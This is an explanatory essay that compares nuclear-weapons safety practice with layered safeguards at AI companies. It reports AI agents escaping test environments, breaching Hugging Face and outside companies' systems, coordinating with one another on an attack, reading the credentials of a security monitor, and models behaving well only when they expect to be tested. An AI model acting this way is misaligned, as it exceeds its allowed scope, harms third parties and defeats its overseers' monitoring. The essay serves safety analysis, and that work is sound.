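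OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its detection of this kind of behavior by studying this incident. The estimate also omits how many harmless runs the same monitors would have flagged in those weeks, which would have affected how likely a tired responder was to believe the real warning. Judging that likelihood requires a record of the alerts that led nowhere and the reasons people gave at the time for carrying on. NORAD had no such record of its random computer faults before June 1980, so nobody can check whether the display of May 28 was as ordinary as it seemed.

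## Safeguards that fail together or create new dangers

If people sometimes misread an alarm, the usual remedy is to add another safeguard behind them, which engineers call redundancy. Airliners carry more engines than they need to stay in the air. An AI company may keep its agents inside a closed network and also monitor what they do there, in case the network isn't actually closed. Redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, but only under conditions that organizations often neglect to check. Some backups fail along with the thing they back up, and others create new dangers.

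### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a safeguard misses 1 dangerous event in 100. If a second safeguard is equally good and completely independent, both will miss the same event only 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). A third would lower the rate to 1 in a million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea of combining safeguards this way to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer.

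Multiplying also lets engineers claim reliability they could never observe. US aviation regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and no laboratory can run a test that long. Engineers can instead test one part to a modest standard, install two, and multiply their probabilities of failure.

Two safeguards that each miss 1 event in 100 will together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Suppose instead that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause lets through 1 event in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), and the remaining failures coincide about 1 time in 12,000 (0.009 × 0.009). Together the safeguards then miss about 1 event in 900, which is roughly a ninth of what one safeguard alone would miss but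 about eleven times what two independent safeguards would miss.

A third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. If the shared cause disables all three, the rate of missed events falls only from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000. Looking for the shared causes would help much more. If staff could cut these from a tenth of all failures to a hundredth, two safeguards would miss only about 1 event in 5,000.

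### What backups have in common

Common-mode failure has surprised even the aviation industry, which takes redundancy unusually seriously. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. Engineers had considered losing all four so unlikely that airlines taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after the plane glided down out of the ash.

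Safeguards sometimes fail together because they share a design. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer generated a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup was identical and shut down for the same reason, within milliseconds of the first. Safeguards can also fail together because the same people maintain them. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner that lost several engines in one flight because the same mechanics had worked on all of them and left the same seals out of each.

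Engineers try to avoid such failures by building the backup differently from the original. They may use separate teams, or require the teams to use different methods. Experiments suggest that this helps, but that different designs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Designers with similar training tend to make similar assumptions about which conditions are normal. For example, two engines that can each survive a four-pound bird will both have trouble with a twenty-pound swan, however different they are inside.

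Safeguards help more if they also depend on different information. US Navy navigators fix a ship's position by satellite and again from its bearing to landmarks. When the two positions agree, the navigators have good reason to trust them. NORAD's staff did something similar in June 1980 when they checked a warning against sensor data, which showed no launches. The data had not passed through the faulty chip, so the chip could not corrupt both the warning and the data.

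A backup can also fail while idle, and nobody finds out until it is needed. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because it had a seldom-used spare component that could break without any sign. The plane might then fly for a long time one failure away from disaster.

### The bomber over Thule

Thule Air Base, in northwestern Greenland, had a large radar for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If SAC lost contact with the radar, its officers in Nebraska would not know whether missiles had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. From 1961 SAC therefore kept a B-52 circling near the base so that the crew could see whether it was still there. The plane was part of the airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air at all hours.

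The patrol soon proved useful. In November 1961 SAC lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same moment. The supposedly independent telephone lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a single fault had cut them off. SAC put its bomber crews on alert. The B-52 near Thule, whose radio did not depend on the relay station, then confirmed that nothing had happened to the base.

On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out aboard the patrol bomber after someone put foam cushions near a heating vent. The seven crew members could not put out the fire and abandoned the plane, and one of them died. The bomber crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

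In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan considers what would have happened if the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion at the base. SAC would have lost the radar, its communications with Thule, and the bomber whose crew was there to explain such a loss of contact. The Air Force's detectors might also have reported a nuclear explosion. Officers would have treated these signals as independent evidence of an attack, even though a cabin fire could have caused them all.

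This was unlikely. Weapons designers had worked to prevent a nuclear explosion in this kind of accident, and they succeeded. By 1968 the United States also had warning radars in Alaska and England, which would have shown no missiles. But the patrol was meant to make a false alarm less likely, so any fair estimate of its value has to subtract the false alarms it could have caused.

### The cost of added parts

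NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 also began with a safeguard, the messages it sent continuously to test its lines. If NORAD had tested the lines less often or in some other way, a failing chip would have done less harm.

Backups need a person or a device to notice that a part has failed, work out which one, and switch to the spare. If engineers back up this arrangement too, they need something to manage that backup, so they eventually have to rely on a component that has no backup. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 misidentified which engine was failing and shut down the good one. This left them without a backup, and the plane crashed near Kegworth in England.

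Downer shows how extra parts can raise the total risk with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the plane. With a single engine, the chance of losing the plane is 10 percent. With two engines it falls to 2.8 percent, since the plane is lost only if both engines stop or one of them explodes. With four engines it rises again to 3.9 percent, because all four will almost never stop on the same flight, but any of them might explode. Boeing reasoned the same way, with far smaller probabilities, when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines.

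### How many guards

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. An extra guard, like an extra engine, can do harm, because he may be working with the attackers, and one insider may be enough to defeat all the other guards.

People also behave differently from engines because they know about one another. A guard who believes that colleagues are keeping watch may watch less carefully. Sagan calls this social shirking, and psychologists have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Managers may feel so well protected that they take more risks, such as running more dangerous facilities. Sagan calls this overcompensation.

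Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects that nobody noticed the mistake partly because there were so many reviewers, though it may simply have been hard to see. He adds a problem that is not on Sagan's list. The most dedicated employees will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of their work, by propping a locked door open with a wastebasket or writing a difficult password on a note.

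Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examined in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. One guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack. Each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so two guards are each 60 percent effective and three are each 45 percent effective. The force succeeds if at least one guard does, so n guards with effectiveness e have a 1 − (1 − e)^n chance of stopping an attack. For two guards, that is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. Adding more guards lowers the total, which reaches zero at six because every guard relies on the others to act and none does.

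Bunn found it plausible that guards make one another less careful, but not that they do so by a fixed number of points. Many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not think that a sixth guard makes the first five useless. He suggested multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every addition, which is also a loss of 15 percent. He then tried a milder loss of 5 percent. The rules give these totals:

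| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, the total peaks at about 92 percent with five guards, then declines slowly to about 70 percent with fifteen. With 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there. Under Sagan's rule, a manager would stop at two guards, while Bunn's milder rule would justify at least twice as many. Nobody had measured which rule was most accurate, and Bunn thought the answer probably varied between facilities and cultures.

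Guards may even become more effective as their numbers grow. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. One traitor would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty. Having more guards also makes it possible to require two people for every critical task, as the military does when handling nuclear weapons.

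Bunn gave Sagan some further support by noting that managers who enlarge a guard force in a hurry may lengthen shifts, shorten training and rush background checks. There was some evidence that all of this had happened at US plants after 2001. His main point was that researchers could test the matter rather than rely on reasoning alone. US nuclear facilities already staged mock attacks with harmless weapons, which researchers could use to compare forces of different sizes. The results would be imperfect, since guards who know that a test is under way are unlikely to shirk.

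### A simulation of Sagan's argument

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. The simulated force begins with eight guards when it needs ten, and administrators hire more whenever they perceive a gap in security. With no other effects in the model, hiring closes the gap.

The result changes when the guard force can outgrow the managers' capacity to supervise it, which makes it easier for attackers to place accomplices inside. Security rises at first but starts to fall before it reaches the target. The administrators respond to the decline by hiring more guards, which makes security worse, until they run out of money. In this simulation, common-mode failure is enough to make the policy backfire.

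Shirking alone wastes money but does not make the policy backfire. Combined with infiltration, it speeds up the decline, because less effective guards create pressure to hire more. Overcompensation alone does not backfire either. In the short run it softens the effect of infiltration, since administrators cut back their risky work when they notice that security is poor. Over time, though, they keep expanding that work whenever they feel safe, so even a weak attacker eventually becomes a serious threat.

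Ghaffarzadegan had no data on real guard forces, and some of these results follow from numbers he chose. He assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 percent of normal, however large the force, so his model cannot produce the collapse in Sagan's. Even so, shirking leaves twelve guards doing the work of about eight, and it takes eighteen to do the work of the ten that the facility originally needed. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short paper in formal economics, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Adding people can make a system less reliable if each relies on the others' efforts, but it makes the system more reliable if slacking off a little already saves each person most of the trouble.

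In the simulation, the administrators' ability to keep track of the guards mattered more than the number of guards. When administrators expanded their capacity to supervise as they added guards, security stayed close to the target.

### The call for nuclear-style layers in AI

In October 2026 David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team and published an essay in *The Atlantic* explaining why. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. He argued that AI companies should work like the aviation or nuclear power industries. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be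 regulated like nuclear power plants*).

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports the staffer's view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but can no longer rely on that approach. He wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to take the necessary care, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

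Robinson points to civilian industries as models, and airliners are good evidence that redundancy can work. But aviation needed more than added layers to become safe. Regulators require manufacturers to separate engines and wiring so that one failure does not spread, and engineers try to map how each part's failure could affect the others. Robinson's proposal includes this careful, time-consuming planning, which is also how engineers find the causes of failure that layers share. A company that adds layers without this planning may get the rate of 1 in 900 while believing that it has 1 in 10,000.

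Inexperience may be a problem too. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's account of the essay, reports that Robinson had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. It also reports that after the Hugging Face incident, a monitoring system at OpenAI raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. A monitor that can only raise an alarm is an incomplete layer of protection because it fails whenever nobody responds in time.

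OpenAI has already adopted the idea of layered safeguards, which its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls "defense in depth". During research, the company contains models in closed environments. When its own staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors their behavior closely, and for public release it adds protections against misuse. OpenAI had earlier organized its response to the Hugging Face incident similarly, under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

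A single cause could make several of these safeguards fail together, although they are different enough that this should be less likely. A model that can recognize a test might pass its alignment evaluations and also behave well whenever it expects to be watched, and Robinson warns that models are getting better at recognizing tests. Containment and monitoring may share computers. In July the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Enclosures that look separate may also be connected, as in that evaluation, where all the agents could reach the same software service.

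This case also shows slight signs of overcompensation. If OpenAI's staff had trusted the containment less, they might have hesitated to turn off some of the usual safeguards for that evaluation.

Backups can fail silently at AI companies too. According to the Chinese account, Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally switching off its safeguards through a configuration error. Until something goes wrong, a safeguard that is off by mistake can look the same as one that is on but has nothing to detect.

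### Models that make the same mistakes

AI companies can use one model to check another's work, which is much cheaper than having people read everything. The check is less useful if both models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions.

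On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would give the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60 percent of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture.

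More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buying the best model from each of several companies therefore may not provide the independence a buyer hopes for. Kim and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

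Kim and colleagues then examined how one model grades others without an answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company. A company that evaluates its new model with its previous one could therefore overestimate the new model in some areas, and the scores would not reveal the error.

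A simulated job market shows how shared judgment weakens redundancy. Each of 20 employers interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If each employer had chosen its quarter at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have gotten no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors do not explain the whole difference, but the 20 rankings clearly provided much less redundancy than 20 independent ones would have.

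These results do not directly show how likely two AI monitors are to both miss a dangerous action. The leaderboard figures show how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Answering exam questions also differs from spotting misconduct, and the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's. If the link between accuracy and shared errors has held, current models share even more errors, but someone would have to measure this for monitoring specifically.

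Agents can also lose their independence by communicating. Two agents may behave independently when a company tests each one alone but not once they can exchange messages, whereas two engines that are independent at takeoff usually stay that way unless something damages both. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another in July, but hundreds of those that found a way to communicate joined the same attack.

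### When another layer helps

A new safeguard helps most when it depends on something different from the existing ones. The bomber near Thule was useful in 1961 because it did not need the telephone lines. At an AI company, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and a separate system that records network traffic are likely to miss different things. Two models from the same family reading the same text are a weaker combination. A human reviewer who sees only a summary written by one of those models adds less protection than it seems.

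Companies can also test how independent their safeguards are. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 incident in 100, and staff test both on the same 10,000 staged incidents. If the monitors are independent, they should both miss about 1 of those incidents. If a tenth of their failures share a cause, they should both miss about 11. Aircraft engineers can rarely run this kind of test, because the failure rates they need to confirm are far too low to observe. AI companies can run it in software, and their monitors probably fail often enough for shared misses to show up. But if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, these tests have the same problem as Bunn's mock attacks.

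Whether extra reviewers help depends on the approval rules. If any one of three reviewers can approve a change, each may assume that the others have looked closely, and one careless or dishonest reviewer can let a bad change through. If two named people must both approve turning off a safeguard, one person's mistake is not enough to turn it off. They may still approve each other's decisions without checking them, so each needs to be responsible for a separate part of the work.

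Managers also have to be able to supervise the safeguards they add. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, the same hiring policy succeeded or failed depending on whether supervision grew with the guard force. If an AI company doubles the number of automated monitors, it will get more alerts, and each will get less attention if the same few people have to answer them.

Finally, a layer can be adequate against one threat and useless against another. Bunn objected that Sagan gave percentages without specifying whom the guards were supposed to stop, since a force that can easily defeat three attackers may lose to ten. US regulators specify the number and abilities of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat, and they raised this standard for power plants in 2003. For an AI company, the attacker may be its own model, which becomes more capable with each generation. The company therefore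 has to retest its safeguards against each new model, even if the same safeguards held against the previous one.

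## When readiness competes with safety

Even a safeguard that works may add weight to a bomb, use up computing power or delay a test, and the people who bear these burdens are often not the people it protects. The conflict between safety and readiness was extreme for US nuclear forces, because political leaders demanded weapons that were always ready for use but never went off by accident or without permission. Sagan calls this pair of demands the "always/never dilemma", a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver, in the passage from *The Limits of Safety* that Milan reproduces.

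### Why the two demands conflict

A lock that keeps a bomb from going off in a fire might also jam in a war. How much readiness a bomb loses for a given gain in safety depends on the design. Suppose a bomb works only if its lock opens, and the lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening in an accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming when a crew needs it. If engineers add a second, independent lock of the same kind, the chance that both open in an accident is 1 in a million, and the chance that at least one jams in war is about 1 in 500. The second lock makes an accidental explosion a thousand times less likely but adds about one dud per thousand bombs.

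Other safety choices reduce a weapon's performance more. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), which three physicists led by Sidney Drell wrote after reviewing the arsenal, compares two kinds of explosive that can start a warhead's nuclear reaction. The conventional kind can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the "insensitive" kind needs an impact at 1,200 or more. But the insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it, and a missile cannot carry the heavier warhead as far.

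Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Under that wording, the military's requirements came first and safety got what was left.

### Airborne alert

SAC ran its airborne alert because it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground. Bombers in the air were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack, and they flew routes from which they could continue to their targets. But the flights also exposed the bombs to the risks of very long flights, including midair refueling.

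On January 17, 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker while refueling off the coast of southern Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two planes died. Three of the bomber's four thermonuclear bombs fell around the village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Navy took about eighty days to recover the fourth bomb from the sea.

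By 1966 the military argument for keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air had weakened, because the United States had hundreds of missiles in underground silos and more on submarines, and a surprise attack could not easily have destroyed them all. That year Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending the flights, known as airborne alert. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. One of these bombers crashed near Thule in January 1968, and SAC then stopped flying nuclear weapons on alert.

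The compromise had reduced the number of flights but left each one about as dangerous as before. Ending the flights removed that danger. The Drell panel reported that from then until its review in 1990, no accident with a US nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium. There had been two such accidents in about seven years of regular flights. That is a small sample, but the same rate would imply about six more in the next 22 years. Weapons and handling also improved over that time, so the end of airborne alert was probably not the only reason there were none.

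The civilian agency that built the weapons made a similar decision in the 1970s. It studied its shipments by road, rail and air, found that crashes on takeoff and landing were the main source of intolerable risk, and stopped the flights. By 1990 its successor, the Energy Department, flew warheads only if they contained insensitive explosive. The Drell panel found that the Defense Department, which had to move weapons overseas, had no such rule.

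### Sixteen years of warnings

SAC still kept loaded bombers beside its runways, ready to take off at short notice. If one caught fire, safety depended on how its weapons were built.

In March 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) explains the reasoning. Stevens had managed nuclear safety at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. The old requirement was a chance of no more than 1 in a million, but it did not specify whether that was per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. If it was per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would have had a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion, which no politician could have defended. The new limits were 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or about 1 in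 100,000 for the arsenal, and 1 in a million per weapon for each accident. Carl Walske, the official who issued the limits, wrote that he understood they would not add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

By 1972 Sandia had a design that could meet the limits. Earlier safety devices responded to a simple 28-volt current, which a short circuit might also supply. The new design put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier with two locks, called strong links. One opened only when the crew sent a coded signal, and the other only when the bomb's motion matched a real flight to a target. A third component, the weak link, was essential to detonation and failed at a lower temperature than the locks, so a fire would disable the bomb before the locks failed. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, summarizes the approach as isolation, incompatibility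 and inoperability. She credits its success to simple mechanical parts whose behavior engineers could be very sure of.

Older bombs lacked all this. At the end of 1973 Robert Peurifoy, who ran weapon development at Sandia, concluded that the bombs aboard alert aircraft were a serious risk and proposed refitting them. The first opposition came from his own laboratory. At a meeting in February 1974, two vice presidents successfully argued against the refit, saying that it would imply Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

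Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, went to Washington instead. In November 1974 Fowler sent a formal letter to the civilian agency, recommending that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four others. In the meantime, he wanted the secretary of defense to know about the risk and the military to keep these weapons on quick-reaction alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". According to Stevens, the response was mostly to delay by requesting detailed studies. Sandia briefed visiting officials and showed them weapon parts that its engineers had burned and crushed. By 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing.

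In 1979 the Pentagon accepted the goal in principle, but it preferred to wait for replacement weapons and would consider refitting old ones only if that did not interfere with producing new ones. It approved two refit programs, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. The policy had a reasonable basis, since a refit is wasted on a bomb that will soon be retired. But factory capacity was limited, and officials had decided to give new weapons priority. Meanwhile the old bombs stayed on alert, putting aircrews and people living near the bases at risk.

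Stevens took part in these disputes and openly sides with Sandia, so his account of other people's motives needs some caution. But outsiders confirmed the delay. A presidential task group wrote in 1985 that engineers had identified in 1973 how to improve safety, and that it was "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of US nuclear weapons had the modern detonation-safety system, and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive.

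### What finally changed the priorities

The most worrying weapon was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that SAC's alert bombers carried. Engineers had warned since 1974 that a fire could start while a crew practiced starting the engines, or that another plane could crash into the parked bombers. In 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the senior council responsible for nuclear weapons to hear about the danger and received no reply. Sandia's president raised it with the undersecretary of energy, who agreed that it was serious, and the Energy and Defense departments then exchanged letters that Stevens considers evasive. The following year Sandia's president received a draft letter addressed to the undersecretary, but he softened it, sent it to someone more junior, and got no reply.

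Peurifoy had some luck. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia and took an interest in Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn was about to see the new energy secretary and promised to raise the issue. In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned, and *The Washington Post* reported the dispute. In June the House Armed Services Committee appointed the Drell panel, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers. A joint study a month later confirmed that the missile was not safe enough.

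Cheney therefore acted before he had the study that others had been waiting for. Publicity surely mattered, but so did the end of the Cold War, which made a missile on permanent alert less valuable. The record does not show which mattered more, but the decision took very little time once someone with enough authority wanted to make it.

The Drell panel's discussion of the Trident II, a new submarine missile, shows how military needs could shape a design for decades. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for its W88 warhead. Using the safer insensitive explosive would have meant a somewhat smaller yield, a range about 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials also judged the safety benefit to be minor because submarines load their missiles in isolated places. By 1990 the panel was less sure of that, because the warheads sat around a rocket motor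 that could detonate in a loading accident, and new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some US warheads than previously believed.

The panel also pointed out that arms-control agreements might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile. A safer Trident with a lighter load could then fly farther than the existing one, so the Navy would not have to trade range for safety. The Navy nevertheless kept the W88 with its conventional explosive.

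Retiring weapons solved the problem for most of the arsenal. Careful handling had made accidents rarer, but it could not change what a bomb would do in a fire. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, which the New Mexico advocacy group published later in the 1990s, credits retirements with resolving much of what had troubled the panel. It says the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk were to retire more weapons and change how the military operated the rest.

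### Testing AI models without safeguards

For AI companies, the equivalent of military readiness is capability. They want models that can do as much as possible, and tests that show how much the models can do.

A company learns little about whether its model could break into a bank if the model refuses to try. OpenAI therefore ran the ExploitGym evaluation without its usual classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The results help the company decide what safeguards a model will need on release. Anthropic also leaves such safeguards off and calls this "standard for cybersecurity evaluations". In some of its tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet by mistake, and they broke into three companies' systems. The earliest incident was in April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23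 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

A filter that blocks all hacking would leave a test of this kind with nothing to measure, but an instruction to stay within the test, or a monitor that reads what the agents are doing, need not stop a model from attacking its assigned target. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software of its public coding product, Codex. In these preliminary experiments, the change could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that another Codex feature, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

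At least part of the risk in July therefore seems to have been unnecessary for the measurement. A company would still have to check that the added instructions do not reduce a model's effort on the task, because then the test would understate its abilities.

Researchers also want agents to have access to software and the internet. A programming agent that can't install anything or look anything up is a poor stand-in for one that customers will use. OpenAI's research environment gave some agents limited browsing and let others fetch software from an internal service. The service was meant to reduce contact with public sites and make research run more reliably, but the agents used it to get out of the environment. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

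The gap between internal and public safeguards extends beyond tests of hacking. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters at a September 2026 briefing that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing. He also said that the evaluations companies publish may not represent the settings in which the models run (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI acknowledges that its research work often lacks the safeguards of its products. Before July, it mainly monitored internal coding and the training runs it thought riskiest, and left other work with tools unmonitored.

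A company may run its newest and least understood model under its weakest protections. To reduce this risk, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to cover most internal uses of its frontier agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### The cost of OpenAI's new controls

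OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models to check their behavior and its own safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Experts estimated that the computing for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

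Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing a model uses while it works on tasks. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller, for example 10 percent if the monitored work made up half of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. OpenAI therefore pays for the monitoring, which probably uses computers that its research teams would otherwise have used.

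Some of those teams work on safety. Many training runs and evaluations of Astra, a new model with especially strong hacking abilities, were still on hold in August because staff had not moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which limited the harm to that research. The Pentagon made the opposite choice in 1979, when it put new weapons ahead of refits.

OpenAI also acted much faster than the nuclear establishment. Ten years passed between Fowler's letter and the first modifications, while OpenAI changed its controls within weeks. Stopping a training run is easier than rebuilding thousands of bombs. OpenAI also controlled both the work and the money, and it had just had a public failure. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had made them more urgent.

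The company's own rules may have helped too. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and Forlini reports that the company had committed in the framework to pausing development at that point. With a threshold set in advance, staff don't have to argue for a pause when everyone is in a hurry. But Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training a second time.

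### Where the comparison weakens

Flying with live nuclear weapons did not make SAC's bombers any safer, but capable AI models can contribute to safety. Researchers cannot study how a strong model misbehaves without having one, and an overly artificial test may miss the behavior they are looking for. OpenAI also expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

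This is a good reason to run some dangerous tests, but it can also excuse almost anything a company already wants to do. The Sandia vice presidents who opposed the refit made the same kind of argument, and better weapons really were on the way. A company can test the argument by asking whether the safety research needs this particular model, whether it needs these safeguards off, and whether it has to happen before the containment is ready. A test of maximum hacking ability may need that model with its safeguards off, but it may be able to wait for the containment.

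Better engineering can also serve both readiness and safety, so the two conflict less often than they may seem to. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board. If staff removed any impossible tasks, the scores would be more informative and fewer agents would have a reason to look for a way around the test.

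The nuclear engineers' best solution, making a bomb safe in a fire with a few simple parts, is harder to copy because nobody can yet build an equivalent safeguard into a language model. But a company can simplify the model's surroundings. OpenAI has been removing vulnerable shared services from its research systems, which is more like ending airborne alert than asking pilots to fly more carefully. Leveson argues that safety in complex systems will sometimes require giving up some of a system's capabilities. For an AI company, this could mean running some experiments more slowly or without any connection to other systems.

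### A safety authority that can stop the work

Sandia's engineers could warn about a weapon but had no power to take it off alert. When a new committee took up the SRAM-A in 1989, Stevens calculated that the Defense Department could outvote the Energy Department five to one, or six to two with the co-chairs' votes, and the Energy Department had no veto. The Drell panel found similar problems in other weapon safety review groups. The service that used a weapon always chaired the review, and most of the members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired one safety committee whose members included two-star officers, so he risked his career if he pressed them too hard.

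The panel proposed Red Teams to look for dangers that a weapon's designers had missed. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could review it. To make the reviewers both independent and expert, the panel wanted the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which competed to design warheads, to lead the reviews of each other's designs. If a Red Team and the designers could not agree, the team could appeal to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, "the burden of proof must be placed on proving the system to be safe".

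An AI company could copy much of this. Researchers from one team could review another team's training runs and evaluations, as long as the managers of that work had no say over the reviewers' pay or promotion. The reviewers would need to be able to report directly to the chief executive and the board. They would also need automatic access to alerts and records, because otherwise they would have to suspect a problem before they knew to ask for them.

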